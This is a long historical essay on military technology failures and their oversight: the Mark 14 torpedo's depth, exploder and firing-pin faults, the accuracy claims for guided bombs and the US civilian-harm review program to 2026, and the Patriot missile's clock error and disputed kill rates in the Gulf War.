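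Part of the error came from the heavier warhead. The rest came from moving the depth mechanism to the tapering tail, where water flowing past lowers the pressure on the torpedo's skin. This effect grows with the square of the speed. At 45 knots, the full pressure of the oncoming water equals the pressure of 88 feet of depth, so a reading low by only a ninth of that would send a torpedo ten feet too deep.

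Newport missed this because its depth recorder also took in water through the torpedo's skin, at a place where the pressure was low by almost the same amount, so the recorder and the depth mechanism agreed and were both wrong. Lowering the recorder into still water would not have exposed the fault, which appeared only when the torpedo was moving. HistoryNet calls the coincidence pure bad luck, but luck was only part of it, because Newport had chosen to check one pressure reading against another. It sometimes fired torpedoes through nets, and when the nets and the recorder gave different depths, it trusted the recorder. Its engineers had some excuse, because a net hangs crookedly in a current.

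Captains could now compensate by setting their torpedoes shallower. Moving the pressure intake took much longer, and modified torpedoes began to appear only in the second half of 1943.

### Exploding too early

Correcting the depth brought more hits but not many more sinkings. Suppose, for illustration, that three independent faults each spoil half of all well-aimed shots, so that only one in eight succeeds. Repairing one fault doubles the success rate to one in four, but captains still see three out of four well-aimed shots fail and may doubt that any fault has been repaired.

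The Mark 14's faults were harder to separate because they interacted. When torpedoes ran far below a ship, the magnetic exploder often did nothing, and people could blame the depth. Once captains set them shallow enough to hit a ship's side, the torpedoes entered its magnetic field horizontally and could explode as much as 50 feet short of the hull, which could look like a hit through a periscope. According to Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*, the Pacific submarines fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed 211 ships, but postwar study of Japanese records reduced this to 109. The captains' mistaken claims had made the torpedo look about twice as effective as it was.

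Captains thought about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early. The bureau used the same captains' combat reports and put the figure at no more than 2 per cent. Cox writes that nearly all the captains asked to switch off the magnetic exploder and that their superiors refused. Some switched it off anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used extra torpedoes. Refusing the requests made the records less reliable for anyone trying to diagnose the fault.

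The exploder had leaks and electrical faults, and Newport had tested it under different magnetic conditions from those in much of the submarine war. It responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field under a ship. These changes are sharpest where the Earth's field is steep, as it is off Rhode Island, and weaker near the equator, where much of the submarine war took place. The Navy had taken magnetic readings at the equator in the early 1930s, but the bureau did not draw the right conclusion from them. The German and British navies had similar trouble and gave up their own magnetic exploders early in the war.

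On 9 April 1943 the submarine Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven exploded early, and the attack lightly damaged only one carrier. Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines from Pearl Harbor, also knew of early explosions from decoded Japanese messages. He asked Admiral Nimitz for permission to switch off the magnetic exploders, and Nimitz gave the order on 24 June, eighteen months after Jacobs tried it. *Torpedoes* dates the order a month later, but Cox and the Naval Submarine League agree on June.

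Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped develop the exploder, now commanded submarines in Australia and kept the exploder in use there for at least another five months. He feared that the Navy would otherwise abandon the idea for the rest of the war. He wrote "We are licked" in his diary when he had to give way.

### Tinosa and the firing pin

With the magnetic exploder off, torpedoes had to hit a ship to explode. On 24 July 1943 Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit of the submarine Tinosa attacked the Tonan Maru No. 3, a 19,000-ton tanker sailing alone. Two of his first six torpedoes exploded near the stern and stopped the ship. He then moved to about 875 yards off its side, the position recommended in training, and fired nine more, one at a time. All nine hit and none exploded. In his patrol report, quoted by the Submarine Force Museum, Daspit described one that struck the hull, turned right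 and jumped out of the water: "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this." He took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where inspectors found nothing wrong with it.

At the end of August, Lockwood had a submarine fire torpedoes at underwater cliffs off the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe. The first two exploded but the third did not. Divers recovered it, at some risk, and technicians found that the firing pin's guides had bent and that the pin had struck the caps too weakly to set them off.

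The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path, so a head-on collision jammed it sideways against its guides. Newport had seen something like this in the 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, which worked at the speeds of the time. Impact forces rise roughly with the square of speed, so going from 33.5 knots to 46 almost doubled them. A glancing blow was gentler and left the pin free to move, so a torpedo was more likely to explode after a glancing hit than after a well-aimed, head-on one.

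Lockwood's staff tested this by dropping warheads without explosive down a wire from a crane onto steel plates. The drop was 90 feet, from which an object lands at about 45 knots (*v* = √(2*gh*)). Seven out of ten failed when they hit the plate squarely. At a 45-degree angle the failure rate was half that, and at a still sharper angle every exploder worked. If the true failure rate for square hits was 70 per cent, the probability of Daspit's nine duds in a row was only about 4 per cent, so either he was very unlucky or the fault was worse in service than in the crane tests.

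Lockwood told his captains to attack from an angle while the Pearl Harbor workshops made lighter pins, which pressed less hard on the guides. Another submarine fired seven torpedoes with the new pins at the cliffs, and six exploded. HistoryNet compares this with the 70 per cent failure rate in the crane tests, but the fairer comparison is with the earlier cliff test, in which two of three had exploded. The cliff tests were too small to show an improvement by themselves, and the case for the new pin rested more on the bent guides and on how the failures varied with the angle. Submarines began to receive the new pins that autumn, within three months of Tinosa's attack.

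### Lockwood and the bureau

Each investigation went quickly once someone with enough authority ordered a proper test. A captain could only report what had happened on his own patrol, and the bureau could answer that he had missed. According to Cox, the Navy relieved several captains for supposed incompetence or timidity, justly in some cases. Lockwood could borrow a torpedo from a crew, test it, repeat the test when the bureau objected, and change the orders for every boat under him. King and Nimitz also listened to him. At a conference in Washington, he suggested that somebody design a boat hook for ripping the plates off enemy ships if the bureau could not supply working torpedoes.

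Lockwood kept the magnetic exploder in use for months after his captains had lost faith in it, because it was supposed to sink shallow-draft ships that an ordinary torpedo might miss. The Naval Submarine League warns that submariners later claimed too much of the credit for fixing the torpedo. The Bureau of Ordnance had recommended a stronger firing spring before the end of 1942, and it independently discovered the jamming firing pin when it fired torpedoes at armour plate in Chesapeake Bay. The final repair combined the bureau's spring with the lighter pin developed at Pearl Harbor.

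The bureau had a better case than the submariners acknowledged. Torpedoes were so scarce in 1942 that some submarines sailed with an older model, and any torpedo used in a test was unavailable for a patrol. In mid-1943 the fleet's own submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported only nine contact-exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots. Some captains reported hits with over 60 per cent of their torpedoes and others with under 10 per cent, which suggested that skill mattered. None of this explains why the bureau did not test sooner, since Lockwood's first measurements needed only a fishing net and three torpedoes.

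In these disputes, submarine captains doubted the torpedo more than its engineers did. Donald MacKenzie found the opposite with nuclear missiles, which committed users doubted less than the engineers. Missile crews never fired their weapons in war, so they couldn't watch them fail in combat as the captains did. Daily use can correct overconfidence, but only if failures are visible and somebody acts on the users' reports.

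In *Damn the torpedoes*, Simsen (2017) draws on Charles Perrow's work on accidents and on the sociology of science to argue that the Navy's denial was inevitable. Germany's experience partly supports this. German torpedoes had almost the same faults and German experts gave many of the same answers, so neither Newport's isolation nor American budgets can be the whole explanation. But the outcome also depended on what navies chose to do. Japan tested its torpedoes extensively with live warheads against real ships, and they were reliable. The German navy's commander had four senior officers court-martialled, and the court convicted them.

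The American penalty was a reprimand from Admiral William Blandy, who had led the Bureau of Ordnance since before Pearl Harbor. In 1943 he wrote to the Newport station that much of its current work could and should have been done years earlier, even on a peacetime budget, and that the failure discredited both the station and the bureau. He also ordered, as permanent policy, that no torpedo device should become standard until it had passed tests in conditions as close as possible to battle. But he let the bureau keep testing its own weapons, and Congress did not give the Pentagon an independent weapons tester until 1983.

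## Guided bombs and the review of civilian harm, 1972 to 2026

American bomber crews in the 1940s could seldom hit a particular building, but later crews with guided bombs usually could. As these bombs became routine, the US military added a safeguard, a standard method for estimating how many civilians a strike would kill. The estimate is useful only if planners can predict where a bomb will land. They make it for a target they have already chosen, so they can't use it to find out that they have chosen the wrong one.

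### Guided bombs become ordinary

A laser-guided bomb has a sensor in its nose and movable fins. Someone in an aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, the sensor detects the reflected light, and the fins steer the bomb towards it. The laser has to stay on the target until the bomb arrives, and cloud, smoke or dust can block it. A satellite-guided bomb uses GPS and motion sensors to steer towards coordinates that the crew enters before release. It works in any weather, and nobody has to see the target.

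American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968 without bringing it down. In March 1967 the Navy hit it with three television-guided bombs, but their warheads were too small for such a solid structure. On 13 May 1972 Air Force fighters attacked with laser-guided bombs weighing 2,000 and 3,000 pounds, and knocked the western span off its support.

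Guided bombs made up well under 1 per cent of what US aircraft dropped in the Vietnam War. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation by Congress's auditor, the GAO, gives a figure of 8 per cent for the Gulf War of 1991, but also a ratio of one guided munition to 19 unguided, which is 5 per cent. The share rose to about a third over Kosovo in 1999, about 60 per cent in Afghanistan in 2001 and about two thirds in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In the air campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, nearly all the bombs were guided.

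At first, cost limited the use of guided bombs. In 1991 an unguided bomb cost $649 on average and a laser-guided one more than $30,000, so guided weapons accounted for 84 per cent of spending on munitions. Some pilots told GAO that they had orders to save guided weapons for valuable targets such as tanks and artillery. Weather also limited their use. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that adds satellite guidance to an ordinary bomb, eased both problems. It cost roughly $20,000 and was first used in combat over Kosovo.

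Satellite guidance also introduced a new kind of mistake. In December 2001 an American air controller in Afghanistan changed the battery in his GPS receiver while he was calling in a strike. The receiver restarted showing its own position, and he passed on those coordinates. The bomb hit the position he had given, killing three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies.

### What counted as a hit in 1991

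The Gulf War established the reputation of guided bombs, and especially of the F-117, a stealth aircraft that dropped them at night. After the war, the Pentagon reported to Congress that F-117s had dropped 2,040 bombs and hit their targets with 1,634, or 80 per cent. Lockheed, which built the aircraft, called this accuracy unprecedented. The Pentagon cited the performance of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs in a 1993 review of what weapons to buy.

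Two members of Congress asked GAO to check such claims. Its staff interviewed more than 100 pilots and combined records of the strikes flown with records of the damage that military intelligence had observed. The staff had damage reports for only 357 of 862 strategic targets. Often several types of aircraft had bombed the same place before anyone assessed it, so nobody could tell which bomb had caused which damage. GAO finished a classified report in 1996 and published most of it in June 1997.

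For the F-117, GAO could use the database of the wing that flew the aircraft, which recorded 1,677 hits, slightly more than the Pentagon had reported. GAO found that 535 of them, about a third, either lacked supporting video or conflicted with other information in the database. There was no video for 96 hits, and for 69 the recording was faulty or did not show the bomb landing. The database had remarks such as "Dud wpn" or "Hit on wrong bunker" beside 49 hits. The largest group was 360 hits for which the database gave a distance by which the bomb had missed its aiming point, in one case about 540 feet. Some hits had more than one of these problems.

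The wing had loosened its standards when the war began. In peacetime training, it called a miss of more than three feet a gross error and counted any bomb without video as a miss. In the war, it counted a bomb as a hit if its staff thought the bomb had probably hurt the enemy. One former intelligence officer told GAO that a large bomb landing four feet from a radar would still have the intended effect. That is reasonable, and half of the hits with recorded distances were within about 16 feet. But the Air Force had told the public that it credited a pilot with a miss for hitting the right building at the wrong spot.

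The wing also accepted F-117 pilots' word when there was no video, reasoning that the aircraft had proved very accurate. This was circular, because the hits without video were part of the evidence for that accuracy. Air Force analysts were stricter with other pilots. They credited pilots of the A-10, an older and cheaper attack aircraft, with only one in three of the tanks they claimed to have destroyed.

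GAO estimated that between 55 and 80 per cent of the bombs had hit. The lower figure discards every doubtful hit, which is surely too harsh. GAO also pointed out that F-117s dropped no bombs in 569 (25 per cent) of their 2,271 planned strikes on particular targets, mostly because of bad weather. The chance that a planned strike would hit its target was therefore 41 to 60 per cent (0.75 × 0.55 to 0.75 × 0.80). GAO still considered this highly effective, and it was far better than American bombers had managed in the 1940s.

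The maker of the most advanced laser guidance system advertised "one target, one bomb", but in a sample of 20 targets, GAO found that aircraft had dropped at least two bombs on each, and four on average. The Pentagon replied that most of these targets were bunkers, shelters and bridges, which often need several direct hits, and GAO agreed. But some of the extra bombs were wasted. Aircraft dropped at least seven on one bunker because planners did not have, or did not use, video showing that the third and fourth had already done enough damage.

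The Pentagon partially agreed with all three of GAO's recommendations, which were to test sensors in realistic conditions, improve damage assessment, and reconsider the mix of guided and unguided weapons. It said it had known the physical limits of lasers and infrared sensors before the war and was already buying better weapons, including JDAM. GAO answered that neither the Pentagon nor its contractors had fully acknowledged those limits, even in reports to Congress, and that only rigorous operational testing would show whether the new weapons overcame them.

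Frederick Frostic, a Pentagon official, called the analysis simplistic, The Spokesman-Review reported at the time. He objected that the advanced weapons had attacked the best-defended targets, so comparing them with older ones was unfair. *GAO Launches a Dud*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, had already criticized the 1996 summary for giving the impression that stealth and guidance made no difference. Frostic had a good point about GAO's comparisons between aircraft, but it does not affect the finding about the F-117's hit rate, which came from the F-117 wing's own records.

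None of these figures measured whether the bombs were aimed at the right target. On 13 February 1991, two bombs from F-117s hit where they were aimed and went through the roof of a shelter in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad. American planners believed the building was a military command post. The bombs killed more than 400 civilians who were sheltering there.

### How planners estimate civilian deaths

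Under the law of war, a commander must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. With unguided bombs, commanders could only guess at that harm. Once bombs landed predictably, specialists could estimate how far the blast and fragments would reach and who was likely to be within that area. The US military calls this collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the policy in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), which replaced a 2007 manual, and they have revised it several times since.

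Analysts first have to establish that a building or vehicle is what they think it is and that they may lawfully attack it. They then check the no-strike list, a database of places such as hospitals, schools, mosques and embassies that the military normally must not attack, and look for other civilian buildings nearby.

If any civilians are within range of the explosion, planners try to reduce the danger. They may choose a smaller bomb, or a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is inside the building, so that the walls and ground absorb some of the blast. They can also change the direction of the attack or wait until the people next door have gone home.

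When some danger to civilians remains, planners estimate casualties from tables of how many people usually occupy each kind of building by day and by night. For example, if the blast from a night strike would reach 10,000 square feet of a neighbouring block of flats, and the table lists two people per 1,000 square feet at night, planners assume 20 people are in that area. If they expect a quarter of the people at that distance to be killed or wounded, they estimate five casualties.

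A strike with a high estimate of civilian deaths goes to a more senior commander for approval, much as a serious hazard in a weapons program goes to a more senior official. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had to approve any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. Commanders may have proposed only strikes they could justify, or the approval may have been a formality.

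The military dropped these numerical limits from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that a limit was a "forcing mechanism" and that without one, commanders might never discuss how many civilian deaths were acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process was rigorous and that it routinely updated the method using data from strikes. Defense Daily also reported an argument for recalibrating the method, since overestimating casualties leads commanders to give up attacks they could have made safely, and underestimating them leads to more civilian deaths than anyone approved.

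Recalibration would not help if planners misidentified the target. The estimate covers the effects of a bomb that works properly and lands where they intend. If they mistake a school for a barracks, they count nobody inside as a civilian, so the estimate includes no deaths among the pupils. It also leaves out people whom nobody has noticed, such as a family driving past.

As guidance improves, choosing the wrong target accounts for a larger share of failed strikes. Suppose planners choose the wrong building once in every 20 strikes. If only one bomb in five hits what the crew aims at, most failures are misses. If 19 in 20 hit, about half the failures come from choosing the wrong building, and the bomb nearly always destroys that building.

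### Belgrade and Kabul

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 other people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav government agency that bought and sold arms, about 300 metres away.

George Tenet, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), explained the mistake to Congress that July. The CIA had proposed the target and had its correct street address, but no map that showed the building. An officer estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on parallel streets, an unreliable method, and chose the wrong building. Planners then looked for the embassy in several databases that were supposed to prevent this kind of accident. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases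 still listed its old address.

The checks were less independent than they seemed, because nobody had updated any of the databases that could have caught the mistake. Any estimate of civilian casualties would have been for the arms agency's offices, not the embassy. The bombs' accuracy did not help either, and less accurate bombs might have missed the embassy.

One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the agency's headquarters and telephoned colleagues in Europe more than once, but his concern never reached anyone senior enough to stop the attack. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer, reprimanded several others and praised the one who had raised the concern. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

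The strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 also hit what its crew aimed at. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans outside the airport, and commanders expected another attack. American drones followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours. Its driver stopped at a place analysts had linked to Islamic State, and men loaded the car with containers analysts took for explosives. When the car reached a courtyard, a drone fired a missile at it.

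The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organization, and the containers held water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at first called the strike righteous. The New York Times traced Ahmadi's movements on the day of the strike and published its findings on 10 September. A week later the Pentagon admitted that it had killed ten civilians.

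Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He blamed mistakes in carrying it out, poor communication and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the analysts suspected Ahmadi, an ordinary day of driving colleagues around looked like preparation for an attack. Said also noted that the drone's video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, although someone watching live could easily have missed it. He recommended that someone on the team be assigned to question the identification.

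### Counting the dead afterwards

Reviewing strikes afterwards should reveal the mistakes that estimates miss. For years, American reviewers relied mainly on their own strike logs and aerial video. They seldom visited the site or spoke to survivors, even though aerial video can't show who was under a collapsed roof.

In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported on their visits to the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five of the strikes by the American-led coalition had killed civilians, whereas the coalition's own figures implied about one in 157. They had looked at only a few areas, so their rate may not hold for the whole war, but even a much lower rate would mean that the coalition had seriously undercounted. In December 2021 the New York Times published Khan's reporting on more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of reported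 civilian casualties, which the newspaper had obtained through information requests and lawsuits.

The Pentagon issued a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, attributes the plan to damning press reports about strikes in Afghanistan and Syria and to pressure from civil society groups. The department was supposed to complete the plan's 133 actions, grouped under 11 objectives, by the end of September 2025. The plan put specialists in the commands that run operations and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train people and collect data. Congress made the center a legal requirement.

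Part of the plan dealt directly with mistaken identification. Staff were to study where civilians lived and worked, as well as where the enemy was. Red teams, whose job is to argue against a plan, were to look for evidence that analysts had the wrong target. The Army reopened a school to train these teams and held its first course in 2023. It also began building a database to store every command's reports of civilian harm in a common format.

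Progress was slow even under the leaders who wanted the plan. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partially completed the other four. Commands struggled to hire qualified people. The committee in charge did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, and it tracked progress with a tool that relied on offices' reports about themselves. The Joint Staff disputed much of this criticism but, according to the inspector general, supplied no additional evidence.

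### The cuts from 2025

In early 2025 the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked senior commanders to consider three options for the program: cut 65 per cent of the staff and keep working, keep a small office in Washington, or close it. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) describes their answers from internal memos. Nine commanders chose the first option, two rejected all three because they wanted to keep everything, and none chose closure. The Army's civilian leadership, however, recommended closing the program.

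Stars and Stripes (2025) reported in March that the department was about to make deep cuts and needed Congress's approval to close the center formally. By June the Army had folded the center into other offices, according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). The center's staff fell from 40 to nine during the year, The Intercept (2026) reported, and the Pentagon began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of harm. Defense One reports that staff across the whole program fell from just under 200 to about two dozen. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had 16 specialists and said it needed at least nine, but kept only one.

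All this happened without a recorded decision, and the inspector general found that Hegseth had still not announced one as of April 2026. Offices had stopped work because they expected the program to end. One official said his command did not want to spend money on something that might soon change. The Army stopped funding the database and the red-team instructors, and the committee in charge had not met since December 2024. The laws requiring the center and a policy on civilian casualties were still in force. The inspector general recommended a plan for complying with them, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that one was needed.

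The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Most of the civilians died in two strikes in Yemen. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. The campaign also used AI to help with targeting. Early reports on the investigation attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, as in Belgrade.

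Eleven senators cited the staff cuts in a letter about the school strike. Officials interviewed for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) thought the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. This is plausible because the program's work included checking how people use a building. But the program had not been tested in a war as large as the one with Iran, and even a full staff might have missed the school. The military opened an investigation in March. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that the military had still not released the results.

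The cuts also made later mistakes harder to confirm. In May the commander of the Iran campaign said that the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). The abandoned database could have helped to corroborate them.

Part of the program may return. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed restoring 70 full-time posts and moving the center from the Army to the Joint Staff, which would make it easier to work with the Navy and Air Force. Seventy posts is about 35 per cent of the original staff, the level nine commanders had chosen a year earlier. In August Defense One still described the plan as a proposal. In September the US sent no delegation when Western governments met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war, although it had helped found the group (Allam and Rose (2026), in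 *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

### Do reviews slow commanders down?

Hegseth told a gathering of generals and admirals that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The argument is that reviews make officers cautious and take too long when a target may move or troops are under fire, and that an enemy who knows the rules can hide among civilians. In February 2025 the acting Army secretary also said the civilian-harm program was redundant because other offices already did similar work.

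Central Command replied that the program made its attacks more effective. A bomb that hits the wrong building wastes an expensive weapon and leaves the real target intact. In its memo to Hegseth's staff, the command predicted that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Officers who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan also argued that civilian deaths helped the enemy recruit. These commanders' view deserves weight because they would have suffered most from any delay the program caused. All such work across the commands cost a modest sum, about $80 million a year.

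Commanders in Kabul were under time pressure because they believed a car bomb might be minutes from the airport. But the drones had followed Ahmadi for about eight hours, long enough for someone to question the analysts' interpretation. In Belgrade, the arms agency's headquarters was not going to move, so taking a few days to check the address would have done little harm. The program could also do much of its work, such as mapping schools and hospitals, before a war began, without delaying anyone.

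The commanders' support is still opinion, and they had an interest in keeping their staff. Neither side has published how many strikes the specialists delayed or stopped, or how often the specialists were right.

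## Automated firing in the Patriot missile system, 1991 to 2005

People planning an air strike often have hours or days to check a target, but a missile defence crew may have about a minute. The US Army's Patriot system therefore automates much of this work, and in one mode it fires unless a person stops it. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The Army had received warnings of both kinds of failure. According to *Patriot*, a profile by the Washington research institute CSIS, the system is still the Army's main air and missile defence, and 18 countries operate it.

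### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and usually eight launchers with four missiles each. The radar sends out pulses, and a computer calculates the position and speed of anything that reflects them. The computer then predicts where the object will be at the next pulse and examines only a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer keeps tracking it.

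The computer classifies the object by comparing its flight path with those of aircraft and various kinds of missile. The battery also sends an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query. Neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set replies.

The operators' role depends on whether Patriot is in semi-automatic or automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps them track and assess targets but cannot fire until they authorize it. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless they intervene. They can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the computer's reasoning.

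An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly. Early studies by Hawley and his colleagues suggested that the software was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But people can't control every step of stopping a ballistic missile in the time available, so crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War.

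### The clock at Dhahran

The Army had designed Patriot to move around Europe and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, the Army kept batteries in fixed positions to protect cities and bases from Iraq's Scuds, Soviet ballistic missiles that Iraq had modified to fly farther. By 25 February 1991, the battery guarding the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours.

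GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced what happened next to the computer's clock, which counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started. To predict a Scud's position, the software had to convert this count into seconds. Binary numbers can't express a tenth exactly, just as decimals can't express a third, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. Each tenth of a second therefore came out too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours the clock counted 3.6 million tenths, so the total error was 3,600,000 × 0.000000095, or about 0.34 seconds. A Scud flying at 2,000 metres a second travels nearly 700 metres in that time. GAO calculated how the error grew:

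| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the range gate, the area where its radar looked for the missile, had shifted by half its own size. This took about 20 hours of continuous operation. At Dhahran the gate had shifted five times that far. The radar searched the wrong part of the sky, the battery did not fire, and the Scud hit a barracks.

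The Army's Patriot project office had known of the fault for two weeks. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Because the shift grew steadily with time, officials could have calculated that it would reach 50 per cent at 20 hours, which was the system's limit. They did not do so because they assumed that other crews never ran the system for eight hours. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned crews about very long run times but did not specify a number of hours.

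The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. GAO attributes the delay to arranging transport in wartime. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, so it may have been in the country when the Scud hit. The battery could have managed without it if ordered to restart its computer every few hours. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, whereas installing new software meant shutting down for at least an hour or two.

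The Israelis found the fault because they had attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders had recorders too, but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. This was a reasonable worry in the middle of a war, but without the recordings the Army lacked its best evidence about how the system was performing.

### How many Scuds did Patriot stop?

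The Dhahran battery could have fired if its clock had been correct, but it might still have missed. Patriot crews engaged about 44 Scuds during the war, and officials at first reported that the crews had stopped every one. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reports that the Army lowered its figure to 96 per cent in March 1991, 69 per cent that May and 59 per cent in April 1992. In September 1992 GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements, and weaker evidence in another 16 per cent.

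These low figures measured how many successes the evidence could support, not how many Scuds Patriot had destroyed. A crew's screen reported a probable kill if the Patriot exploded when and where the computer expected, even if it was too far from the Scud to damage it. GAO found that some operators had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched. The Army also counted a lack of damage on the ground as evidence of success, although some units had not looked for damage. One engineer surveyed the damage in Saudi Arabia days or weeks after the impacts and covered only about a third of the engagements there. His draft report included a photograph of a fuel tank misidentified as a disabled warhead.

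The Army's project office led the evaluation with help from Raytheon, which made Patriot. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* reports that the Army paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis. The evaluators were therefore largely the people who had built or bought the system, as at the Navy's torpedo station.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), challenged the claims in the winter of 1991–92, pointing out that damage in Israel had, if anything, increased after Patriot arrived. He and his colleague George Lewis also studied television footage of the engagements. The cameras took 30 frames a second, and a Scud at high altitude moved about 70 metres between frames. A Patriot had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres of the warhead to destroy it, so the footage was too coarse to prove a hit,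 though it could prove a miss if the explosion was far enough away. Postol and Lewis counted a clear miss only if the gap was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. Filming at an angle makes a gap look smaller, so the true gap was at least as large as it appeared.

Analysts reviewing video of the engagements also looked for flashes where the warheads landed. In the 27 to 29 engagements they could judge, they counted 26 to 28 failures and no destroyed warheads. The Army's success rate allowed for only 18 failures in all 44 engagements, so the Army's rate and the video count could not both be right, even if Patriot had succeeded in every engagement the analysts could not judge.

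Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who testified to Congress on the other side, objected that a Scud moves on before the next frame, so video always shows the Patriot exploding late. This could explain a gap of one frame, but not of three or more. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) concluded that nobody could use the tapes to count hits or misses. It cited experts who said the frame rate was too low, the footage did not show depth, and the tapes might splice together different engagements. GAO did not do its own technical analysis of the tapes, and some of its experts came from companies that had produced or tested Patriot. Postol and Lewis later extended and strengthened their analysis.

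In 1993, the American Physical Society appointed six physicists to look into the dispute. The panel (Sullivan and colleagues) found most of the technical objections to the video analysis weak. It reviewed the method without repeating the measurements, and one member still had doubts about whether the bright object Postol and Lewis followed was the warhead. Stein and Kantelis, both Raytheon employees, and Zimmerman replied to the panel, arguing that Postol and Lewis had defined failure so broadly that Patriot could hardly have succeeded.

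Mitchell (2000), in *Placebo Defense*, writes that supporters of missile defence tried to intimidate Postol and to have his article classified after publication. Mitchell is a severe critic of the Pentagon and relies partly on Postol's own account. Postol's university job gave him more freedom to persist than an Army officer would have had.

*The Golem at Large*, by the sociologists Collins and Pinch, explains why more evidence did not settle the argument over Patriot's performance. When people disagree about what a test should show, they cannot agree on whether it was done properly, because judging that requires knowing the right result, which the test was meant to find. Collins and Pinch call this problem the "experimenter's regress". People who trusted Patriot could take video of a miss as proof that video was a bad way to measure hits. Whether Patriot succeeded also depended on the definition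 of success. The Army counted a Scud as stopped if Patriot destroyed or disabled its warhead or pushed it outside the protected area, while an Israeli assessment counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. Patriot may also have helped to keep Israel out of the war, which would have been a political success regardless of how many Scuds it hit.

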